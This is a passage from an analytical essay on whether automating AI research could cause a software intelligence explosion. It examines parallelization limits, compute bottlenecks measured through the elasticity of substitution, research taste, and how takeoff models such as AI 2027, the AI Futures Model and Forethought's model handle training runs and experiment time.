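Growth in this equation never accelerates, because *a* stays constant. Better AI researchers exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find, so *r*, the number of software doublings from each doubling of accumulated research, is 1. If *r* is above 1, growth follows the pattern in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, where the number of software doublings and the pace of progress both eventually grow by a factor of *r* in each delay.

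With a three-month delay and the r of 1.25 that Davidson's earlier estimate implies, the pace of software improvement would eventually double about every nine months. Faster research would make this acceleration start sooner but wouldn't shorten the doubling time. Burtsev's limit on how fast improvements compound, ln(R)/τ, is equivalent, because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale and R plays the role of r. A fixed delay therefore limits how quickly the pace of improvement can rise, but not how fast software can improve. This long-run growth law applies to a model without randomness; for a version with random progress, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves only that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time.

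The simple equation leaves out saturation, the limit on how much researchers can improve their software with the help of one model. When a is 400, they would have to make their software about a hundred times as good in the first three months with the help of a single old model. If no model could help them raise software beyond five times the level used to train that model, λ could not exceed ln(5)/0.25, or 6.4, however fast they worked. The equation also ignores that when runs start continuously, many are under way at once and have to share the chips. A model that gets only a small share will be weaker than the equation assumes. Both omissions make the growth rates in the table too high, especially in the last row.

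### How much research can happen at once

Automated research could mean running enormous numbers of AI researchers in parallel. Economists' growth models usually allow for some waste when researchers work this way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord describes the "stepping-on-toes effect", in which twice as many researchers working at once achieve less than twice as much because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. But in these models, as under the square-root rule in Cotra's calculation, adding researchers always helps.

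Trammell thinks it implausible that this continues without limit. A company that doubles all its factories can at least make twice as many goods by doing the same things twice, but doing the same research twice is mostly worthless because a second copy of an algorithm adds nothing to the first. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time, and combine the results.

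Trammell gives the example of trying to produce robots faster or more cheaply at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run more tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

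Trammell calls tools like this simulator "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs (such as researchers and computing power) or the technology for using them together. He suspects that the inputs have usually been scarcer, which would explain why economists could leave the technology out of their models. The technology could become the scarcer of the two if the number of AI researchers grew very quickly.

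Suppose a company has 10,000 AI researchers and tools good enough to keep 100,000 usefully busy. If the number of researchers doubles every month while the tools' capacity grows by 30% a month, the company will have more researchers than its tools can support after a little over five months. From then on, effective research grows by 30% a month, even though the number of researchers is still doubling.

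Coordination is one reason for such a limit, because a million AI researchers need a million useful things to do and have to learn from one another's results. Another is serial depth, Trammell's term for steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Trying every option at once wouldn't avoid the wait, because there would be too many options to store. Even if each weight in a model with 10 trillion weights could take only two values, a device that stored every possible version would be too big for light to have crossed in the history of the universe.

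*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates serial depth with Sudoku. Several people can fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each square depends on the others. Extra people don't help with the hard puzzle, even if it takes no more total work than a pile of easy ones. Computer scientists widely believe, though they haven't proved, that some problems computers can solve efficiently are inherently serial in this way.

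Liu and colleagues' examples include physical simulation and sequential decisions, but they don't show that training a language model is inherently serial. They also note that people can sometimes solve a serial problem well enough by approximating the answer in parallel. That may well apply to training, since a company needs a good model and doesn't need the exact weights that a slower, step-by-step run would have produced.

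### Three possible outcomes

In Trammell's model, whether an intelligence explosion occurs, and how fast, depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with effective research inputs, the explosion is unaffected. If it falls somewhat behind, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without starting an explosion.

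Progress might stop accelerating if the tools for dividing up research work improve even a little more slowly than the software. Davidson estimates that the pace of progress doubles after five software doublings. Research capacity also doubles five times over that period, but new ideas get harder to find, which cancels four of the doublings and leaves one to speed up progress. At that rate, ten software doublings would double the pace twice. If slower tools mean that those ten doublings bring only nine doublings of usable research, harder ideas still cancel eight, and the pace doubles once. With eight doublings of usable research, the pace stays constant, and with fewer it slows.

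This calculation assumes that twice as much usable research brings twice as much progress, and the estimate of five is rough. But it shows why Trammell thinks past data can't settle the question. Evidence that algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown suggests an explosion is possible if all the extra researchers can work usefully at once, but it doesn't show whether they can.

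The post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also criticises the past data. Estimates of r for several areas of AI fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. They often count papers or a company's own staff and computing power, which leaves out contributions from elsewhere. An r estimated from human research may also not apply to far larger numbers of AI researchers, who could run out of computing power or of work they can do in parallel.

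### Why AI researchers might work together better than people

Trammell expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly, and he gives several reasons why these limits might matter less for AI. He doesn't conclude that they will prevent or even delay an explosion.

AI researchers could become smarter as well as more numerous. Smarter researchers can choose more useful experiments, which reduces the number that must run one after another. If a project needs ten successive rounds of experiments that last three days each, it takes a month however many researchers work on it. With better choices, it might need only five rounds.

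AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks this could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers a company can use at once. The company would still have a limit, but it might not reach it for some time. AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies either, which some growth models suggest could make a big difference.

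Copies that think alike are also likely to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the similarity of today's AI researchers a severe limitation, but expects that companies will be able to use fine-tuning and continual learning to make them more varied than human teams.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) is more sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. Trammell's reasons for optimism are plausible, but most concern coordination and the quality of ideas. Even a perfectly coordinated and varied team would have to wait for a training run if its next step depended on the result.

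### A test on a small model

Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Researchers could then see when extra agents start mostly repeating one another's work or getting in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. The period should be fixed because a group that works longer also uses up more of the easy improvements. The NanoGPT experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe found diminishing returns to spending, but that alone doesn't show whether the agents were running out of ideas or out of work they could do in parallel.

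In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind the argument, Trammell also suggests studying the history of NanoGPT improvements. Different teams could have found these improvements at the same time if each works equally well without the others. But if many of them help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them one after another, and a larger team would have saved less time.

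Either study would give better evidence than the assumptions in current growth models. But NanoGPT is small, and agents can train it many times during an experiment. The results would be more informative about coordination and how much ideas depend on one another than about research that has to wait months for a large model to train.

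## How far better research can make up for scarce compute

AI researchers have to share a company's chips, no matter how many researchers there are or how well they coordinate. But good researchers may need less computation for the same progress, because they choose better experiments and learn more from each one. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. Amdahl's law corresponds to one particular value of σ, and other values give very different caps on the gains.

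### Amdahl's law as one point on a range

A standard formula for combining two inputs is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the pace of research, L is research labour and K is compute. All three start at 1, so an L of 10 means ten times the starting amount of labour. At that starting point, 1% more labour raises the pace by α%. If σ is 0, extra labour doesn't raise the pace without extra compute. If σ is above 1, either input can replace the other completely.

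Suppose the company gets no more chips, so K stays at 1. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / ((1 − α) + α/L)

This is Amdahl's formula with α in place of f and L in place of s. An α of 0.8 gives the same cap of 5 as the 15-month example. For any σ below 1, the cap with unlimited labour is

(1 / (1 − α))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times as fast research goes when α is 0.8.

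| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 15 | 28 | 43 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 24 | 73 | 625 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40 | 251 | No cap |

The square-root rule in Cotra's calculation is the case where σ is 1 and α is 0.5, which is why it had no cap either.

The last column varies so much because the cap measures how far perfect research could cut the compute needed for each advance. A company that progresses five times as fast on the same chips is using a fifth as much compute per advance. Under Amdahl's law, research can reduce that compute only by eliminating the time chips sit idle. In the 15-month example, instant research would let the company train all the time, but every generation would still need its full run. With a higher σ, researchers also keep finding ways to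 use less computation, so the compute per advance can fall much further before reaching a limit. The exponent in the formula grows faster and faster as σ approaches 1, and at 0.9 the cap is nearly two million.

A company can learn little from early speedups about which row it is in. With ten times the labour, every σ from 0.5 to 1 gives a speedup between 3.6 and 6.3, so a company whose research was going four times as fast could still not know whether it was close to a cap.

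### An attempt to measure σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on prices, because a company minimizing its costs will use σ% more compute per employee if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

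Measured this way, σ came out at 2.58, which would mean no cap. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. They divided each company's research compute by the compute in its training runs to get the number of full-size experiments it could run. With experiments as the input, σ came out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

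Both results come from the same spending. Over these years, companies shifted their budgets from wages towards compute. Raw compute was getting cheaper, so if that is what companies need, they were spending more on it as its price fell, as they would if compute could easily replace people. But training runs grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive. If companies need those experiments, they were spending more because the price had risen, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

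Neither number is reliable. Controlling for the size of training runs completely changed the raw-compute estimate, which Whitfill and Wu point out shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. That estimate also fell to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. But the estimate based on experiments rests on worse data. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Denain and Wu's finding that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year also casts doubt on the ratio, although the two papers may define training differently.

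A more recent review by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calls the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

People who build models of AI progress mostly borrow a σ from the wider economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and lists earlier models that used 0.5 to 0.67. With an α of 0.8, a σ of 0.61 gives a cap of about 12, while the full range runs from no speedup to a cap of about 2,600. But Tadepalli's σ is for replacing one research task with another. The model includes the compute that runs the AI researchers but leaves out the compute for experiments, so it can't be used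 to estimate how well researchers can do without experiments.

### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) starts with the objection he wants to answer. Researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. AI could make those experiments as efficient as possible, but progress would then slow because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments. Epoch AI researchers had supported this objection with an estimate from US manufacturing that σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. With the α of 0.5 that Davidson uses throughout, that estimate gives a cap of about 6. Other economic estimates give caps from about 2 to 100.

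Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that businesses need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

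Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs double, so research goes twice as fast whatever σ is. The post *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* makes the related criticism that the production function describes only what a given amount of labour and compute produces in one period, and leaves out how accumulated ideas make the same chips more productive later.

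This reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to keep up with the largest models, greater efficiency doesn't allow more experiments, because the company uses the same gain to train a more capable model. Davidson answers that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the previous ten years, so the number of near-full-size experiments fell, yet algorithms kept improving. That is good evidence against a σ of zero. But larger training runs may have made some of that progress possible, as Gundlach and colleagues' results on transformers suggest.

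A company could also choose to build smaller models, so that its experiments were close to full size. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one commenter estimates that using a thousandth of the available training compute would set a company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research went 20 times as fast, the company would make that up in under three months. Another commenter doubts that researchers can learn enough from small models. Experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, might never have led to tool use or reasoning models, however many were run, because models that small couldn't learn to use tools or reason.

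Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He expects a high cap for reasons that include better ideas, smaller experiments and improvements to every part of the software. Those reasons may be right, but the production function adds no independent evidence for a high cap, because he chose σ largely to fit the cap. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more cautious. They guessed that abundant AI labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast overall, and stressed that they were very unsure.

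Davidson thinks the value of σ makes little difference within his preferred range until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula gives a larger gap than that suggests: with a thousand times the labour, research goes about 10 times as fast at the bottom of his range and 32 times as fast at the top. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as a rise in effective compute of at least 100,000 times in under a year with no new hardware.

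### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to choose good experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes it as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. The post also quotes the *AI 2027* forecasters, who expected sharply diminishing returns if AI didn't get better at choosing experiments, so even their scenario's 2,000-fold speedup depends on better taste.

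Taste is only one way to get more research from a chip. *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into the number of experiments, the general lessons drawn from each one, and how well researchers choose what to explore. A shortage of chips directly limits only the number of experiments. The researchers Forethought interviewed suggested that AI could remove subtle bugs, watch experiments constantly and stop the unpromising ones early. Some expected these savings to be small.

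Suppose a company learns something useful from one experiment in ten. If its researchers had enough taste to double that share, they would learn as much as they would have with twice as many chips. But choosing better experiments can help at most tenfold, because at that point every experiment is useful. To go further, researchers have to find smaller experiments that are just as informative, or better ideas than the ones they were choosing from.

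Some people expect better research to make up for scarce compute. In the debate that followed Newman's objection, one defender of *AI 2027* guessed that the best employees at AI companies use compute ten times as well as the median employee. An AI ahead of the best employees by twice that gap (two factors of ten) would use compute 100 times as well as they do. This assumes that greater skill keeps improving the use of compute at the same rate far beyond the human range, where nobody has any data.

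Current models have some research taste. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, though only in some situations. In Anthropic's test on real research sessions, its models often improved on researchers' poor decisions but seldom on their strong ones. AI researchers may need many experiments to develop taste, since they have to see which ideas work. Some of what they learn will stop applying as methods change.

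The progress of companies with few chips doesn't show how far their own research makes up for scarce compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. If the smaller companies kept up through better research alone, σ would have to be fairly high, but they can also read published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

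### The slow-company thought experiment

To gauge the value of research labour, Greenblatt asked Newman to imagine an AI company with the same chips as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, none better than average, who think and write code 100 times more slowly. Such a company would surely make much less progress. Greenblatt argued that if slowing researchers down would reduce progress so much, speeding them up should increase it a great deal.

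In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland develop this into a comparison of three companies. They give each company a total of 10 million chip-years and measure working time as the researchers experience it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
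| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company today | Level of the world's 100 best |

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

But under Amdahl's law, slow researchers would also slow a company drastically. If the researchers in the 15-month example worked 100 times more slowly, their 12 months of work would take 1,200. With the three-month run, a generation would take 1,203 months, making the company 80 times slower. If they worked 100 times faster, the company would be only 4.8 times faster. With an α of 0.8, the production function gives an equal slowdown and speedup only when σ is 1, where the company becomes 40 times slower or faster. At a σ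 of 0.8, it becomes 56 times slower or 24 times faster. So someone can agree that SlowCorp would do terribly and still believe that faster researchers can speed a company up by at most 5 times.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply that nothing about today's researchers suggests that returns suddenly fall at their level. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than us could use the same thought experiment to conclude that they would benefit little from becoming like us, and they would be wrong. But we can partly distinguish the two situations. Research work takes 80% of a generation in the example, but it would take 99.8% for researchers 100 times slower, so those slower researchers would have much more to gain from speed.

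Companies may also have adapted to the researchers they have. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farm with 100 times less water would produce far less, but one with 100 times more would hardly benefit. They doubt that AI research is so closely adjusted to its current inputs, because the compute it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and adding more still helps. One commenter objects that this growth was gradual, so researchers had time to adapt their methods. A company that had always had slow researchers would have automated more of its routine testing and learned to finish training runs in a day. Much of SlowCorp's trouble therefore comes from using methods designed for faster people. AutomatedCorp doesn't get a corresponding benefit, although its researchers would have ample time to redesign their methods.

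### Saving runs without saving the wait

The comparison also deliberately leaves out waiting time. AutomatedCorp's researchers experience 50 years in one calendar year, so a three-month training run lasts 12 and a half years for them. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any advantage from running computations for longer, and any trouble SlowCorp would have in spreading its training across more chips.

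The production function also leaves out how long experiments take. With a σ of 1, an α of 0.8 and a thousand times the labour, it gives a speedup of 251, so a company would make a year's progress every day and a half. Many small experiments take longer than that. Chan and colleagues therefore list long training runs as a separate limit from compute, and say there is no direct evidence on how much these runs would slow progress.

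Better choices save time when they eliminate whole training runs, just as they do when they eliminate rounds of small experiments. If a company does its three-month runs one after another and half of them turn out to be useless, researchers with perfect judgement could make the same progress in half the time. But each remaining run would still take three months, since stopping a run early helps only if it is failing. Better researchers can design the next run to be shorter, but that doesn't speed up the one already under way.

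With Greenblatt and Lifland's 20-fold speedup, the company in the 15-month example would make a generation's worth of progress every 23 days. If it still did one three-month training run at a time and every gain had to wait for a new model, each run would have to bring as much progress as four generations do now to keep that pace.

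## How takeoff models represent the loops

Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI would improve once it does much or all of AI research. The six models in this section give very different answers, and they also differ in which parts of the research loops they include. It helps to ask the same five questions of each:

- Does a training run take time?
- Do experiments take as long as before when researchers get faster?
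- Is compute a separate input?
- Do researchers become less productive when many of them work in parallel?
- Does progress have a finite cap?

If a model leaves out the training run, a fast forecast from it isn't evidence that training runs don't matter.

### Two models of the wider economy

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The model's median estimate was three years. Davidson's best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute.

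In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI takes over more tasks in software and hardware research as effective compute grows. Research then speeds up, which raises effective compute further. According to the model's summary, the pace of research depends on compute for experiments as well as on automated labour. In that summary, a better algorithm raises effective compute as soon as researchers find it, with no wait for a training run.

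Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy, which also simulates output, consumption, investment and how compute is divided between training AI and running it. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) that software research in GATE depends on how much the economy invests in it, whereas in Davidson's model better software directly does more research. They say this difference makes GATE's takeoff less aggressive, and they prefer Davidson's approach.

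The two models also have different default ceilings on software efficiency. The ceiling is 10,000 times today's level (about 13 doublings) in GATE and a trillion times today's level (about 40 doublings) in Davidson's model. These ceilings limit how far software can improve but not how fast. If software efficiency doubled every month, it would reach GATE's ceiling in a little over a year.

With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted that AI able to do almost everything would arrive in 2040. Newer data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. But neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims their model is good at predicting what happens after AI fully automates research, when training runs would matter most.

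### Human research time divided by a speedup

The forecast behind *AI 2027* covers that period. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, start with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 copies of it for each of its human researchers. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the same for all research tasks. A "superintelligent AI researcher" surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers. Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

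For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would take without AI help and on fixed hardware. They then divide that time by the factor by which AI speeds up software progress. This factor is 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence.

| Step | Time for people alone | Speedup during the step | Forecast time |
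|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no time at all) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

A short formula comes close to reproducing the last column. If a step would take people H years, and the speedup rises exponentially from a to b as the work gets done, then the step takes

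H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

The second step takes 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(10), or 0.3 years. The formula has no term for a training run or any other fixed wait, so doubling all the speedups would halve the time for every step.

The 80% interval for how long the last step would take people working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the human-only times were probably the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask about them.

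The takeoff forecast does account correctly for ideas getting harder to find. Its human-only times already include this effect, so dividing them by a speedup is legitimate. In a separate model of when the superhuman coder would arrive, the forecasters had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland later called this a mistake, because faster research also uses up good ideas faster.

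### Where the speedups of 5 to 2,000 come from

Waiting for experiments plays a large part in the first speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast but does little to speed up running experiments, discussing the results or deciding what to try next. They estimate how much a company could gain by working around those delays:

- It could give all its chips to its most important project, because that team would always have another experiment ready. This makes research 1.5 to 3 times as fast.
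- Smaller experiments give another factor of 1.2 to 2.
- Catching bugs early and stopping failed runs gives another 1.2 to 2.
- More elaborate experiments give 1.1 to 1.5.
- Blind spots that all the copies share reduce the total by up to 20%.

Together these factors give a speedup of about 5.8, rounded down to 5 in the forecast. So the forecast includes experiment runtime informally, through judgements about how well a company could use its chips.

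The same approach gave a speedup of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high, so they relied on surveys instead. They assumed that a researcher with a tenth of the compute would work 40% as fast, based on a poll of six AI safety researchers that they adjusted for companies that depend more on compute. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this would cut the researchers' pace to 22% of what it would be otherwise, for an overall speedup of 7. (Their formula gives 26%, which makes the speedup nearly 8.) Having 30 times as many researchers triples the pace, and making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. After a reduction for lack of variety among the copies, the total speedup is 26.

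The formula for faster researchers has no cap when extended to higher speeds. It makes progress proportional to the 0.6th power of researchers' speed, so researchers a million times as fast would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. The cap is missing because the survey questions were about having less compute, not about waiting for a computation to finish. A company with plenty of chips would still have to wait a week for a week-long experiment.

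The speedups beyond 25 come from research taste. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of researchers at leading companies, a company whose researchers all had the taste of its best ones would be about 3.25 times as productive as one whose researchers all had median taste. Two gaps of that size multiply to about 10, which raises the speedup from 25 to 250, and another factor of 8 raises it to 2,000. To reach 2,000, AI therefore has to choose and interpret experiments about 80 times as well as the superhuman AI researcher, using the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement over the best people.

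They make the same argument against using Amdahl's law. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Amdahl's formula caps the speedup at 2x, but AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the pace of progress. The argument is right, because the formula limits how fast a company can get through a fixed list of experiments, not how useful each one is. But it doesn't show that taste can improve 80-fold.

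Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a company can use better algorithms almost immediately, so their forecast mostly leaves out delays from training runs. After the superhuman coder arrives in their scenario, the company generally keeps training its existing models, sometimes after distilling them into new ones, rather than retraining from scratch. If the most valuable improvements, such as new architectures, turned out to require retraining from scratch, the forecast would need to include a delay.

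### Unlimited coding on limited compute

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which gives compute a much more explicit role. In the model, a company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run, through the kind of production function described earlier. Research taste multiplies the value of those experiments. The resulting research effort improves software, though each improvement takes more effort than the last.

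The model also penalises parallel work. By default, progress depends roughly on the square root of coding labour, so a hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as much labour.

Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would make software research about 15 times as fast in this model. A company could then write any code instantly, but it would have the same experiment compute and would be no better at choosing experiments. Amdahl's law also gives a finite cap, but this model approaches its cap much more slowly. With the default σ of about 0.87 and a labour share that gives a cap of 15, a hundred times as much coding labour makes research twice as fast, and a million times as much makes it about five times as fast.

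The cap is also very uncertain. The developers' 90% interval for the speedup from unlimited coding is 2x to about 200x. At 2x, automating all coding would give a speedup little larger than the one Anthropic's researchers may already have, while at 200x the cap would hardly matter.

Better taste can take progress beyond this cap. Whether taste alone can make progress accelerate depends on two numbers, m and β. Each time software efficiency doubles, better taste doubles research effort m times. Each software doubling also requires β doublings of accumulated research. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, because research effort then grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Lifland's median estimates were about 0.25 for m and 0.32 for β. From these, the ratio between the length of one doubling of AI's research speedup and the length of the doubling before it is

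2^(β/m − 1)

or about 1.2. So if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 100 days and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 333 days in total. If each instead takes 20% longer than the one before, the first ten would take about seven years. But the estimates are uncertain enough that doublings get faster in 38% of the AI Futures Model's simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as the earlier forecast. Takeoff can also be faster than taste alone would make it because, in the model, the supply of compute can grow and coding can keep improving.

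With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance that it would do so within three. He thought both were too low, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research and production. The model also forecast that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031, three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. About one year of that difference came from adding experiment compute as an input.

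Most of the debate about the AI Futures Model has concerned when AI will be able to do all the coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an alternative with eight parameters instead of 33. Its author objects that one parameter in the larger model, which governs how quickly AI becomes able to do longer tasks, can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

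In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI helps programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar results. The added methods make the start date less dependent on one trend, but they don't estimate how long training takes once research is fast.

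### Experiments that take a fixed time

The AI Futures Model limits how many experiments a company can run but doesn't track how long each one takes. An earlier simulator by Lifland, from 2024, does. The working document *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has its own times for design, programming, running and analysis, and each would multiply the efficiency of the company's algorithms by a certain factor.

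As AI improves, every stage that involves labour gets faster, but the basic runtime of an experiment stays the same. Better monitoring can reduce the effective runtime somewhat, presumably because researchers notice earlier when something has gone wrong. The total time for an experiment is

design + programming + (runtime × monitoring factor) + analysis

where the monitoring factor starts at 1 and falls as AI improves. The company has ten research teams, and each can have at most three experiments running at once. A team prepares its next experiment while earlier ones run, so the waiting partly overlaps with other work.

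Suppose each experiment takes four weeks of labour and two weeks to run. The team can work on the next experiment while one runs, so it finishes one every four weeks. If labour became instant, the team would always have three experiments running and would finish three every two weeks, which is six times the original rate. Amdahl's formula caps the speedup at 3 because it assumes the team does nothing else while an experiment runs.

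The cap depends heavily on how long experiments run. If each experiment takes eight weeks to run, instant labour lets the team finish three every eight weeks instead of two, so the cap is 1.5. If better monitoring cuts a two-week experiment to one week, the cap rises from 6 to 12.

The simulator therefore caps the number of experiments, which limits how fast software can improve. With two-week experiments and instant labour, the ten teams could finish about 780 experiments a year. If each made algorithms 0.1% more efficient on average, efficiency would slightly more than double each year, however fast the AI researchers worked. To improve algorithms faster, the company would need better experiments, shorter ones or more running at once. According to the document, the limit of three per team should probably rise over time, but the simulator keeps it fixed.

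In the simulator, a team with a research taste of 5 picks five experiments at random and runs the one with the highest expected gain per week of labour. That made sense when labour was scarce. Once labour takes almost no time, teams should rank experiments by expected gain per week of runtime instead, but the simulator would still rank them by labour. A note in the document says the choice should ideally take runtime into account.

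The simulator leaves out the training run. When a team finishes analysing an experiment, the gain immediately raises the effective compute of the latest model, and the improved AI speeds up the next round of labour. Lifland also chose by hand how much faster each stage becomes as AI improves. So the simulator is more useful for showing how fixed runtimes limit research than for forecasting the speed of a real takeoff.

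### A forecast that scales with research speed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models no step that takes a fixed amount of time. The paper considers an AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally good ones, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900 while compute stays constant. The model then simulates better software doing more research, which produces still better software.

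The most important input to Forethought's model is the initial speedup in software progress when this AI arrives. Forethought's production function gives a speedup of about 15. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because of a penalty for parallel work, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Survey estimates range from 10 to 28. Forethought uses a lower figure, a median of 8 with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

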